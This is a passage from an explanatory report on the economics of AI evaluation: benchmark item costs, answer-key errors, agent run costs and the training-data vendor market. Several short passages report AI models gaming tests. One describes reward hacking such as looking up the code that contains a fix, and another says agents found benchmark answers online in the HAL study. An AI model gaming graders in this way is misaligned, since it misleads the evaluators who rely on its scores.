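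The comparison with METR's own engineers is less conclusive than it looks, because they already knew the code, while the hired engineers started without that knowledge, as a model usually does. The hired engineers' time is a reasonable standard for someone starting from scratch, but the METR engineers' time matters more to a company that wants to know whether a model could replace an experienced employee. Measuring both would mean paying for two baselines.

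The table puts the three designs side by side. None of them has a published price for every part.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath Tier 4 | METR's 170 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing** | $200 an item in prizes, plus authorship | $7,500 for a problem o4-mini failed | Bounties, total not published |
| **Expert checking** | One to three short reviews, then a second round | Panel of judges, cost not published | Cost not published |
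| **Human baseline** | No published cost | No published cost | At least $880 a task |
| **Grader** | A model compares short answers | A program checks each answer | Automatic scoring |
| **Who bears the cost of failed attempts** | Contributors | Mostly mathematicians | Mostly METR |
| **Source** | Phan and colleagues | Scientific American, Epoch AI | *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* |

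### Errors

Experts make mistakes that reviewers miss. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then went through the results, and in the June revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the benchmark in total. METR also changed or removed 40% of its original tasks, sometimes only to adjust a time estimate.

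The errors had made models look worse at maths than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The old scores were therefore still mostly adequate for choosing between two models, but they understated how close models were to research-level mathematics.

Even a small correction takes work. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade its existing answers. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch had to rerun the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. A full review would cost much more. If an expert spent four hours on each of the 350 problems at $80 an hour, the bill would be $112,000, or $320 a problem.

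Selecting questions that models fail can make errors more common. A model will nearly always "fail" a question with a wrong answer key, because its correct answer doesn't match. Let *e* be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and *p* the share of sound questions that the model solves. If every faulty question survives, the share of faulty questions among the survivors is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)).

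Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key. If the model solves 80% of the questions with correct keys, 21% of the questions it fails have wrong keys. If it solves 95%, the figure is 51%, because the model has filtered out most of the good questions. Reviewers then need to check the remaining questions much more thoroughly than the original error rate would suggest, which makes the five-minute limit in Humanity's Last Exam look risky.

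This probably isn't the main reason for FrontierMath's errors. The $7,500 reward applied to Tier 4, yet the revision affected 38% of Tier 4 problems, not far below the 43% of easier ones. Epoch removed the problems it couldn't fix, which were 7 of the 50 in Tier 4 (14%) and 5 of the other 300 (under 2%).

Software benchmarks have the same trouble. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that decide whether a model's solution works. OpenAI had developers screen the problems before publishing the set in 2024. In February 2026 it released an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if all the unaudited problems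 are sound. OpenAI also found faults in about 30% of the public problems in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type.

SWE-bench reuses bug reports, fixes and tests that programmers had already written for their own purposes, which should make its items cheap to write. But those tests only had to confirm one particular fix, while a benchmark needs tests that accept every correct fix and reject every wrong one. A benchmark maker who reuses existing tests to save money may therefore have to pay for an audit later.

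Better models could make checking cheaper, as Epoch's AI-assisted review suggests. But that help may come late, because a model that can find the errors in a set of hard problems may be close to solving most of them. When Epoch released the corrected FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 was already scoring 88% on Tier 4.

### The cost of Tier 4 per problem and per month

Tier 4 shows how errors and a short useful life change the price. If all 50 original problems earned the $7,500 reward, the rewards would total $375,000. Epoch released the problems in July 2025 and declared the tier saturated about 14 months later, in September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

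| What the $375,000 paid for | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 50 | $7,500 |
| Problems kept in the June 2026 revision | 43 | About $8,700 |
| Problems that needed no correction | 31 | About $12,100 |
| Months before saturation | 14 | About $27,000 |

These figures exclude staff, review, travel, events and the computing needed to run the models. Adding just seven months' pay for a project lead on $200,000 a year would raise the cost of each problem in the revision from about $8,700 to $11,400. However, the total could be lower than $375,000 if Epoch accepted some problems without paying the full reward.

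Fourteen months is a generous estimate of the tier's useful life, because a test separates models poorly when they all score near zero or all score near 100%. In July 2025, Epoch AI gave xAI's Grok 4 a score of 2%, with a margin of error of two points. *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved six problems, or 13%. By June 2026 the best score was 88%. The test distinguished models best in the months in between, but the problems still contained the errors for nearly all of that time, and the corrected version lasted about three months.

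$27,000 a month is a tiny sum for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but it would be a noticeable expense for a university department, especially since the department would have to start again on a harder set before the first one was two years old.

### Comparison with professional exams

Organisations that license doctors or accountants also need difficult questions with reliable answers. The usual estimate for a high-stakes exam is $1,500 to $2,500 an item, from Lawrence Rudner's 2010 chapter on the Graduate Management Admission Test. That exam is for business-school applicants, but licensing bodies follow similar steps. Experts write the questions, colleagues review them, and candidates try them out before they count towards a score. The figure would be higher today because of inflation.

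Humanity's Last Exam paid prizes far below Rudner's range, partly because so many people worked for authorship. Epoch's advertised rates for question writers, $380 to $1,400, are also below that range, but they don't cover a project lead or a human baseline. In rewards alone, a Tier 4 problem that survived the revision cost 3.5 to 6 times as much as an exam item.

The bigger difference is how long the item lasts. Next year's candidates will be about as able as this year's, so an exam board can keep a question for years if nobody leaks it. A $2,500 question that stays in use for five years comes to about $42 a month. A Tier 4 problem that costs $8,700 and lasts 14 months comes to about $620 a month, roughly 15 times as much.

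Exam boards also have a cheap way to find mistakes: when the strongest candidates keep getting a question wrong, they check the answer key. Epoch could not use this method with people, because very few mathematicians can solve any given Tier 4 problem and none has tried them all. Only models were regularly tested on the whole set, and for the first few months they failed nearly every problem, so their failures did little to show which problems had errors.

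## What it costs to run a test and repeat it

Each attempt a model makes at a benchmark task costs money, even after the task has been built. Early benchmarks for language models required one short answer per question. In newer ones, a model can work for hours with software tools, and some require it to train another model. Testing one model once can cost less than a dollar or nearly $10,000, depending on the benchmark and the model.

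### Why running costs rose

The cost of an evaluation is roughly

cost = items × attempts per item × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + hardware.

A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and developers charge different prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists prices from $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to $15 and $75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At the Opus prices, a multiple-choice question of 500 tokens with a five-token answer costs less than a cent. An agent that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 for one task costs $3.75, almost 500 times as much. The same task would cost about two cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much of the agent's reading is repetition, because the model usually rereads its earlier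 steps before taking the next one.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public comparison of agents, based at Princeton University. To set it up, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. An evaluation cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate websites. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected that evaluation to cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project.

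The scaffold also makes a large difference to the cost, so an evaluator can't predict the bill from a model's price list. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and completed 42%. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports that in a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups by Exgentic, the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

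Evaluators also choose how many tokens an agent may use, and a low limit can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models solved around 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. Each time AISI doubled the budget, the success rate rose by about the same amount, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. When AISI estimates time horizons, it sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens because without one the models succeed too often for the calculation to work, but it acknowledges that this understates their ability. In a separate experiment on simulated computer networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that more would still have helped. AISI concluded that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget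 tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Not every test needs such a large budget. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget, according to The Decoder. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But tasks that take human experts longer generally use more tokens. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of the institute's cybersecurity tasks, token use followed a power law, with each doubling of expert time multiplying the tokens by about the same factor.

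Some tests also need hardware for training models. OpenAI's MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for each of 75 machine learning competitions, or 1,800 GPU-hours. The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, tests a new model design by training it from scratch five times on each dataset, with different settings. That makes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, so the test takes 80 times as much computing as training the model once.

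*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch, is expensive both to run and to grade. A 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400, or $8,000 for all 20. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the researchers built an automatic grader using a smaller model, o3-mini, at $66 per paper. Grading all 20 attempts this way adds $1,320, for a total of $9,320. Using o1 as the grader would have cost $830 per paper, and it agreed with human graders only about one percentage point more often.

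The table gives the cost of testing one model once, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. HELM is Stanford University's broad test of language models.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Short answers** | | |
| HELM (2022) | Answer questions in 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 |
| **Agent runs** | | |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests | $0.31–$180 |
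| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that require web searches | $7.80–$2,829 |
| **Tasks that involve training models** | | |
| RE-Bench | Attempt seven research engineering tasks | $140–$840, for GPUs only |
| The Well | Learn from 16 scientific datasets | About $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
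| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

HELM could cost more to run than PaperBench because it has tens of thousands of questions. But its evaluators could leave out most of them, which is much harder with PaperBench's 20 papers.

### What repeats add

Most of these prices cover a single attempt at each item. Agents may fail a task they completed an hour earlier, so evaluators need to repeat tests to find out how reliable a model is. Running the HAL study eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost about $76,000 for one model.

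Repeating a test can change the conclusion. On TAU-bench, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight runs of a task. If every task had the same 60% chance of success and the runs were independent, the eight-run rate would be 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The actual rate is much higher because agents complete some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. A company that wants to use the agent needs to know which tasks it completes reliably, and it can't learn this from a single run.

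However, repeating a test doesn't make up for having too few problems. Suppose a model always solves 25 of the 50 problems in SWE-bench Verified Mini and always fails the other 25. It will score exactly 50% on all eight repeats, but it could easily have scored differently on another set of 50 problems. The standard error from having so few problems is about seven percentage points, and someone has to write more problems to reduce it.

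Evaluators also pay for runs they later have to throw away. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a set of TAU-bench runs, then used a language model to search the logs and found that the scaffold's instructions contained examples from the benchmark itself. They discarded the results.

### Ways to save

The simplest way to save money is to run fewer test items. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for HELM that gives each model a quick test and then tests only those near the top more thoroughly. This cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 with minor changes to the ranking. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 selected questions to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions.

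Rankings change little after such large cuts partly because many of the models have very different scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) examined how well small tests separate similar models. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method of selecting questions correctly ranked models 3.5 points apart at least 80% of the time. Comparing similar models often took 250 questions, and at that size a random sample did about as well as the more elaborate methods. The full test has 12,032 questions, about 48 times as many. Shortening a test isn't the only source of imprecision, since Perlitz and colleagues found that even the whole of HELM couldn't reliably identify the best model.

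Agent benchmarks have far fewer items to cut. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, has 89 tasks, so a hundredfold reduction would leave less than one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents completed. If an agent has a probability *p* of completing a task, the result's information about the agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but less than 0.05 when *p* is 95%. The 30–70% rule removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, which made them 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper to run and kept the rankings close to the originals.

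This method works only after five to ten agents have completed the full benchmark, and a sudden jump in ability can make the chosen tasks too easy. It also predicts rankings much better than scores. That is a serious weakness in a test for danger, because a government needs to know whether a model can break into a network, which its rank doesn't show. Worse, the method removes the tasks most likely to reveal a new ability, those that fewer than 30% of agents have completed.

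Nobody has a general method for shortening tests that involve training models. Starace and colleagues released a version of PaperBench that grades an agent's code without running it, at a cost of about $4,200. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so scores on the cheaper version account for less than a quarter of the variation in scores on the full one.

Evaluators could also avoid paying for the same runs twice by sharing detailed results. A developer, a university group and an auditor may each test the same model on the same benchmark and publish only a final score. Kapoor and colleagues released all their logs, so Ndzomga, who had also worked on HAL, could study 242 runs without spending another $46,000 or so to repeat them. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish a table with one row for each agent and task, which costs them almost nothing. The EvalEval Coalition's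 project Every Eval Ever provides a common format for sharing such results.

Shared logs don't help evaluate a model that nobody has tested yet, and they can go out of date because some providers change the model behind a name without telling users. They may also reveal the test's contents. In the HAL study, agents found one benchmark's answers online in eight cases, either in the published dataset or in research papers.

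### Why the newest models cost more to test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

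Both can happen at once because the best models are larger and use more tokens. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was, but the newest model needs 100 times as much computing to score slightly higher than the last one. Testing the newest model then costs ten times as much as testing the last one did, even though matching the old score now costs a tenth as much.

Both trends are imprecise. The rise is based on the few models that set records, and the data for SWE-bench Verified are so limited that prices for a given score may not have fallen at all. The average cost of running that benchmark stayed roughly constant, though testing some models cost thousands of dollars.

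Researchers also disagree about whether the hourly cost of agents rises as their tasks get longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that charts of time horizons leave out the cost of the work, and he saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found instead that the cost of an agent relative to a human had not increased across successive leading models. Even if that ratio stays constant, testing will cost more as tasks get longer. If an agent costs 1/32 as much as a person paid $80 an hour, an attempt at a one-hour task costs $2.50 and an attempt at a 16-hour task costs $40.

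An evaluator could save money by waiting. If PaperBench followed the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found, reaching the same score would cost $950 to $1,900 after a year instead of $9,500. But by then the ability would be cheap for everyone else too, including people who want to misuse it. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year, and warned that without it, people may not foresee the effects of abilities that are about to become widely available.

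### Less time before release

Some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. This is consistent with SecureBio's access to Astra, which lasted four business days. Testers often have to share a single connection to the model, with a limit on how much they can use it.

Such a limit can matter more than money. Suppose an evaluator wants to make eight attempts at each of 50 tasks, with 10 million tokens per attempt, or 4 billion tokens in total. If the developer allows 200,000 tokens a minute, the runs will take almost 14 days. An evaluator with only four days could make about two attempts per task, however large its budget. Even at OpenAI, Starace and colleagues could not finish testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a released model, on PaperBench because of Anthropic's usage limits.

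Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the independent evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal tests, long before release. Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training for this reason. That would give them more time, but also more versions of each model to test. The developers of Pythia, a family of 16 research models, released 154 versions of each to show how they changed during training. Perlitz and colleagues noted that testing every version of a model can cost more than training it.

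### Who is priced out

These costs are trivial for a large developer. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, so a $320,000 HAL study with eight repeats costs less than 1% as much as one training run. That $320,000 is about 4% of METR's total spending in 2024 and 3% of CAISI's annual budget.

Most university groups cannot afford to run a test and repeat it. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts at each paper, would cost about $171,000. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton funded the HAL team's $40,000 study, and the team also had free use of OpenAI's models, which were among those it was testing.

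Other expenses can exceed the cost of computing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten of them would cost more than repeating the HAL study eight times.

Universities can still afford a lot of testing. Running a typical agent once on seven of HAL's benchmarks costs about $800 by Ndzomga's figures, and dropping the easiest and hardest tasks would cut that by more than half. But universities mostly can't afford long, repeated runs of the newest models, from which governments and the public would learn the most about new dangers. Private firms such as Artificial Analysis can afford large-scale testing, but Gundlach and colleagues note that these firms share only some of their data publicly.

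## How AI training competes for the same experts and tasks

A hard task with a reliable grader can improve a model as well as measure it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. If the developer keeps the task out of training, the same grader can measure what the model can do. Developers spend far more on training tasks than anyone spends on public tests, so benchmark makers compete for experts as some of the smallest buyers in the market.

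### One task, two uses

A developer that buys tasks for training usually buys training environments, which include a task, an automatic grader, and whatever the model needs to work on the task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a simulated copy of Airbnb's website. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks its answer. A benchmark maker could use the same environment unchanged.

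Both kinds of buyer also look for similar qualities in tasks. The people Barber and Denain interviewed cared most about preventing "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. In a software task, for example, the model might look up a later version of the code that contains the fix. METR changed or removed some of its own tasks because of loopholes like this.

Tasks must also be the right difficulty for current models. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts, and a 92% chance in 128. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer might discard the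 task.

Benchmark makers can use most of that range, but they also want some tasks that no model can do yet, so that the test stays useful for longer. Buyers of training tasks are wary of such tasks, because a task that every model fails may be impossible. One founder would accept one only if another person had solved it without seeing the answer, which amounts to a small human baseline.

Training a model on a task makes the task much less informative as a test of that model, which may do well on it without being able to do a new one. A secret test can be used for training at any time, but it can't then be a clean test again for the models that learned from it.

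### What developers pay

According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That is five times the $200 million in recorded funding for METR, Vals AI and the British and American government testers. Kourabi and Patel (2026) believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, published their article, *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed the figures.

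Even $1 billion for environments is small beside the cost of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The environments would cost about 2.5% of that, so Anthropic could pay much more for them without greatly changing its total budget.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a simple website copy at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, but a developer can use it for hundreds of tasks and reuse it for later models.

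The usual price of a training task is close to what Epoch AI offered for a benchmark question, roughly $380 to $1,400. Hourly pay also looks similar. Experts who train models through Mercor, one of the largest firms in the market, earn up to $100 an hour, according to Минфин's *Стартап Mercор платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), citing Business Insider. METR offered $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses, to people who attempted its tasks. Developers therefore seem to outspend benchmark makers mainly because they buy many more hours and tasks, and less because they pay more for each.

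Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that customers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task. A benchmark maker who buys from a vendor needs exclusive use, because otherwise developers may train on the same tasks. The interviewees did not specify whether the usual range of $200 to $2,000 per task is for shared or exclusive use. If it is for shared tasks, an exclusive one would cost $800 to $10,000.

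Developers also have reason to pay well for training tasks because each one uses a lot of computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that this computing will soon cost a few thousand dollars per task. Suppose an attempt uses 100,000 tokens at $15 per million, the price of xAI's Grok 4 when Mechanize made its estimate. Each attempt costs $1.50, so 64 attempts in each of five training runs cost $480. If attempts become five times as long, the cost rises to $2,400. Saving $500 on the task would then not be worth it if the cheaper grader rewarded wrong answers.

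Mechanize sells training tasks, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. A hundred short attempts at ten cents each would cost only $10, which would make a $2,000 task hard to justify.

### How large the vendors have become

Most published revenue figures are annual run rates, which multiply a recent month's revenue by 12 and so overstate what a fast-growing company has earned. Mercor reached a run rate of $2 billion in June 2026, but its revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, calculates that this was about 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies roughly $360 million for that year.

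Contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor's customers pay, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*.

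By July, Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day. At that rate, it took less than an hour to pay out as much as the $150,000 METR spent on timing people, and three hours to match the prize pool of Humanity's Last Exam.

Other vendors have grown quickly too. Handshake began as a job site for graduates, and Hornstein and Weinberg put its AI training business at nearly $1 billion a year in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Snorkel AI, which grew out of a Stanford laboratory, increased its run rate more than seventeenfold in a year, its chief executive said in Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reported a fivefold rise in eight months at micro1, which recruits professionals for AI work.

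| Vendor | Earlier annual revenue or run rate | Latest run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $760 million (end of 2025) | $3 billion (October 2026) | Sacra |
| Handshake, AI training only | $550 million | Nearly $1 billion (2026) | Hornstein and Weinberg |
| Surge AI | No comparable figure | About $1 billion (January 2026) | Kourabi and Patel |
| micro1 | $100 million | $500 million (2026) | Inc. Russia |
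| Snorkel AI | About $20 million (September 2025) | Over $350 million (September 2026) | Reuters |
| Scale AI | Over $1.4 billion (2024) | No comparable figure | Kourabi and Patel |

The latest run rates add up to nearly $6 billion, excluding Scale AI, which lost several large customers after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. The total is rough because the figures are from different months and some are estimates. It also leaves out tasks that developers create themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own data team to rely less on vendors, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing substantially more of this work in-house.

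Some of the $6 billion pays for evaluation. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to 1. If the same ratio held for the revenue of all these vendors, benchmarks would account for 5–9% of it, or about $280 million to $530 million. That would be more than the $200 million in recorded evaluation funding, and most of it would probably pay for tests that only the customer sees. But the ratio is one person's guess about the number of requests, and a benchmark may cost more or less than a training environment.

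Investors expect the market to keep growing. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a $20 billion valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Vals AI, whose main business is evaluation, was valued at a fiftieth of that when it raised money in August.

### Pay for hard tasks at micro1

If developers are competing for scarce experts, people who can do the hardest tasks should earn noticeably more. Esposito and Zhang (2026) examine this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, using pay data from micro1 on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these professionals earned about 15–25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. The premium was 35–50% for those in the top quartile for task difficulty and scarce credentials, and there was almost no premium for routine tasks.

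Esposito and Zhang also divided the tasks into four groups by difficulty. After adjusting for profession, credentials and experience, they found that people doing the hardest quarter earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than people doing the easiest quarter. The gap remained large when they also adjusted for how long the tasks took. In law, the extra pay went mainly to work on interpreting statutes and on cases without a clear precedent. In medicine, it went to cases with unusual symptoms.

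These tasks resemble the ones that make a benchmark hard. Esposito and Zhang take the pay gap as support for a model in which the cost of good test items rises ever faster as AI improves. The paper reports premiums but not hourly rates by profession, so it can't show whether a doctor costs a benchmark maker more than a lawyer.

The pay figures come from an unpublished manuscript that Esposito and Zhang wrote with micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, and one of its technical staff, so they are not independent of the company. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists Esposito as micro1's chief economist and Zhang as affiliated with Harvard University. Micro1 makes money by supplying experts, and Ansari has predicted that human data will become a $1 trillion-a-year market. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but outsiders can't yet check them.

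The average premium is also an imperfect measure of how scarce experts are. Professionals who could earn more in their main job have little reason to join the platform, so those who do join will tend to earn a premium even if experts are plentiful. Contractors may also need higher hourly pay to make up for insecure work and missing benefits. The gap between hard and easy tasks is stronger evidence that some kinds of expertise are scarce, because everyone in that comparison works through micro1 and so these two problems don't explain it as easily.

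The data don't show that training caused the scarcity, because they mix training with evaluation work. A hard task would also probably pay more than an easy one even if only benchmark makers were hiring. To find out whether developers are pushing up the price, researchers would have to track pay for the same kind of task over several years, or ask experts which benchmark projects they had turned down and why. No study appears to have done either.

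### Are benchmark makers losing experts?

Training demand could hurt benchmarks even if hourly rates stay the same. Most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam earned their writers authorship but no money. An expert who can now sell the same kind of work by the hour has less reason to do it for credit. Sacra estimates that Mercor's run rate was $34.6 million at the end of 2024, compared with $3 billion in October 2026, so paid offers must have become much easier to find.

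However, accounts from people in the industry cast doubt on a general shortage of experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard", and that managing them and checking their work was the difficult part. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor recruits many educated people who can't find jobs in their own fields. Some contractors accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them work on another project at a much lower rate, which a company struggling to keep experts would be unlikely to do.

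In February 2026, Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, an average of roughly $50 each, or half an hour of work at $100 an hour. Many of them presumably did no work on a typical day, so a benchmark maker who wanted to commission a few hundred questions could probably have hired some of them.

Competition is likely to matter more for the few people who can run a task-writing project. They have to judge which tasks are hard for current models, spot loopholes in graders, and notice when a contractor has let a chatbot write the answers. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies said the best people for creating training tasks are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". If developers agree, they will try to hire from the groups that produce good public tests. This fits METR's trouble recruiting researchers despite having money,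 though that trouble could have other causes.

Training demand can also help benchmark makers by giving more people practice at writing tasks and graders. To create GDPval, a test of professional work with more than 1,000 tasks across 44 occupations, OpenAI worked with experts who averaged 14 years of experience. Kourabi and Patel note that developers hire similar experts for training environments. A benchmark maker can now find such people through a vendor that has already interviewed them, instead of approaching them one at a time.

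Vendors are starting to sell evaluation directly. Reuters reported that Snorkel AI plans to support evaluations by third parties. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims that the company uses the same experts and evaluation methods for AI labs and for other businesses. The claim is partly an advertisement, since Foody was announcing Mercor's new funding, but it is plausible because sharing staff and methods would be cheaper for Mercor than keeping them separate.

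Software tools spread even more easily than staff. An automated process built for SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark, searched about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and kept 21,336 usable tasks, checking that the tests fail before the known fix and pass after it. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, and Kourabi and Patel expect other developers to automate the work similarly. Developers can therefore often create coding tasks for training without hiring new experts, and benchmark makers can use the same methods. Law and medicine have no equivalent store of finished work with tests attached, so competition for experts is probably stronger in those fields.

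AI developers also sometimes help repair public benchmarks by reporting faults. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer, for example by editing a spreadsheet. Its creators spent more than 400 hours checking it before its release in 2024, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and others later reported about 300 problems, according to AfterQuery's *Evaluation Dataset Design for Frontier Models*. Ten people from the OSWorld team then did most of the repair work over two months. At 160 hours a month each, that is 3,200 hours, about eight times as long as the original checks.

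The help therefore goes mainly to benchmark makers who can pay a vendor or assign staff to maintenance. A university group that relied on volunteers may find them harder to recruit and still be unable to afford professionals. Training demand has probably made good project leads harder to hire, while ordinary task writers may be easier to find than they were two years ago.

### Why training tasks stay private

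If developers released the tasks they buy, evaluators could have thousands of new items without paying to write them. Kourabi and Patel report that most environment companies keep their products closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. The vendor therefore often has no right to publish a task.

The buyer has little reason to publish the tasks either. Competitors could learn from them which abilities a developer is trying to improve and how it rewards the model, and could train on the same tasks. After Mercor disclosed a hack in spring 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company, and Futurism judged that the main worry was exposing training methods to rival labs.

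Even vendors that don't sell exclusively to one customer would lose money by publishing their tasks, because nobody would need to buy them once they were free. Micro1 can sell some of its data to several customers at a gross margin of 80–90%, according to Inc. Russia, because reselling it takes almost no extra work.

Old tasks make poor tests, even though they might seem easier to give away. The developer has already trained on them, so its models would have an advantage over those of companies that hadn't. The tasks developers have discarded, which they would miss least, are already becoming too easy for the best systems.

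A vendor could set aside some tasks from each batch for an independent evaluator before any customer trained on the rest. This would keep the exact tasks secret, but a model that had practised on 900 tasks about filing expenses would be unusually well prepared for the other 100. Its score would measure how well it had learned that type of task, and might be a poor measure of its ability to do office work in general.

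Some companies share environments openly. Prime Intellect runs a public hub for them and has paid people to build new ones, including some based on well-known benchmarks. This helps researchers outside the large companies train and test models, but it also turns public tests into training material, so evaluators who want a secret test still have to commission new tasks.

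## Why the benefits of a good test do not return to its maker

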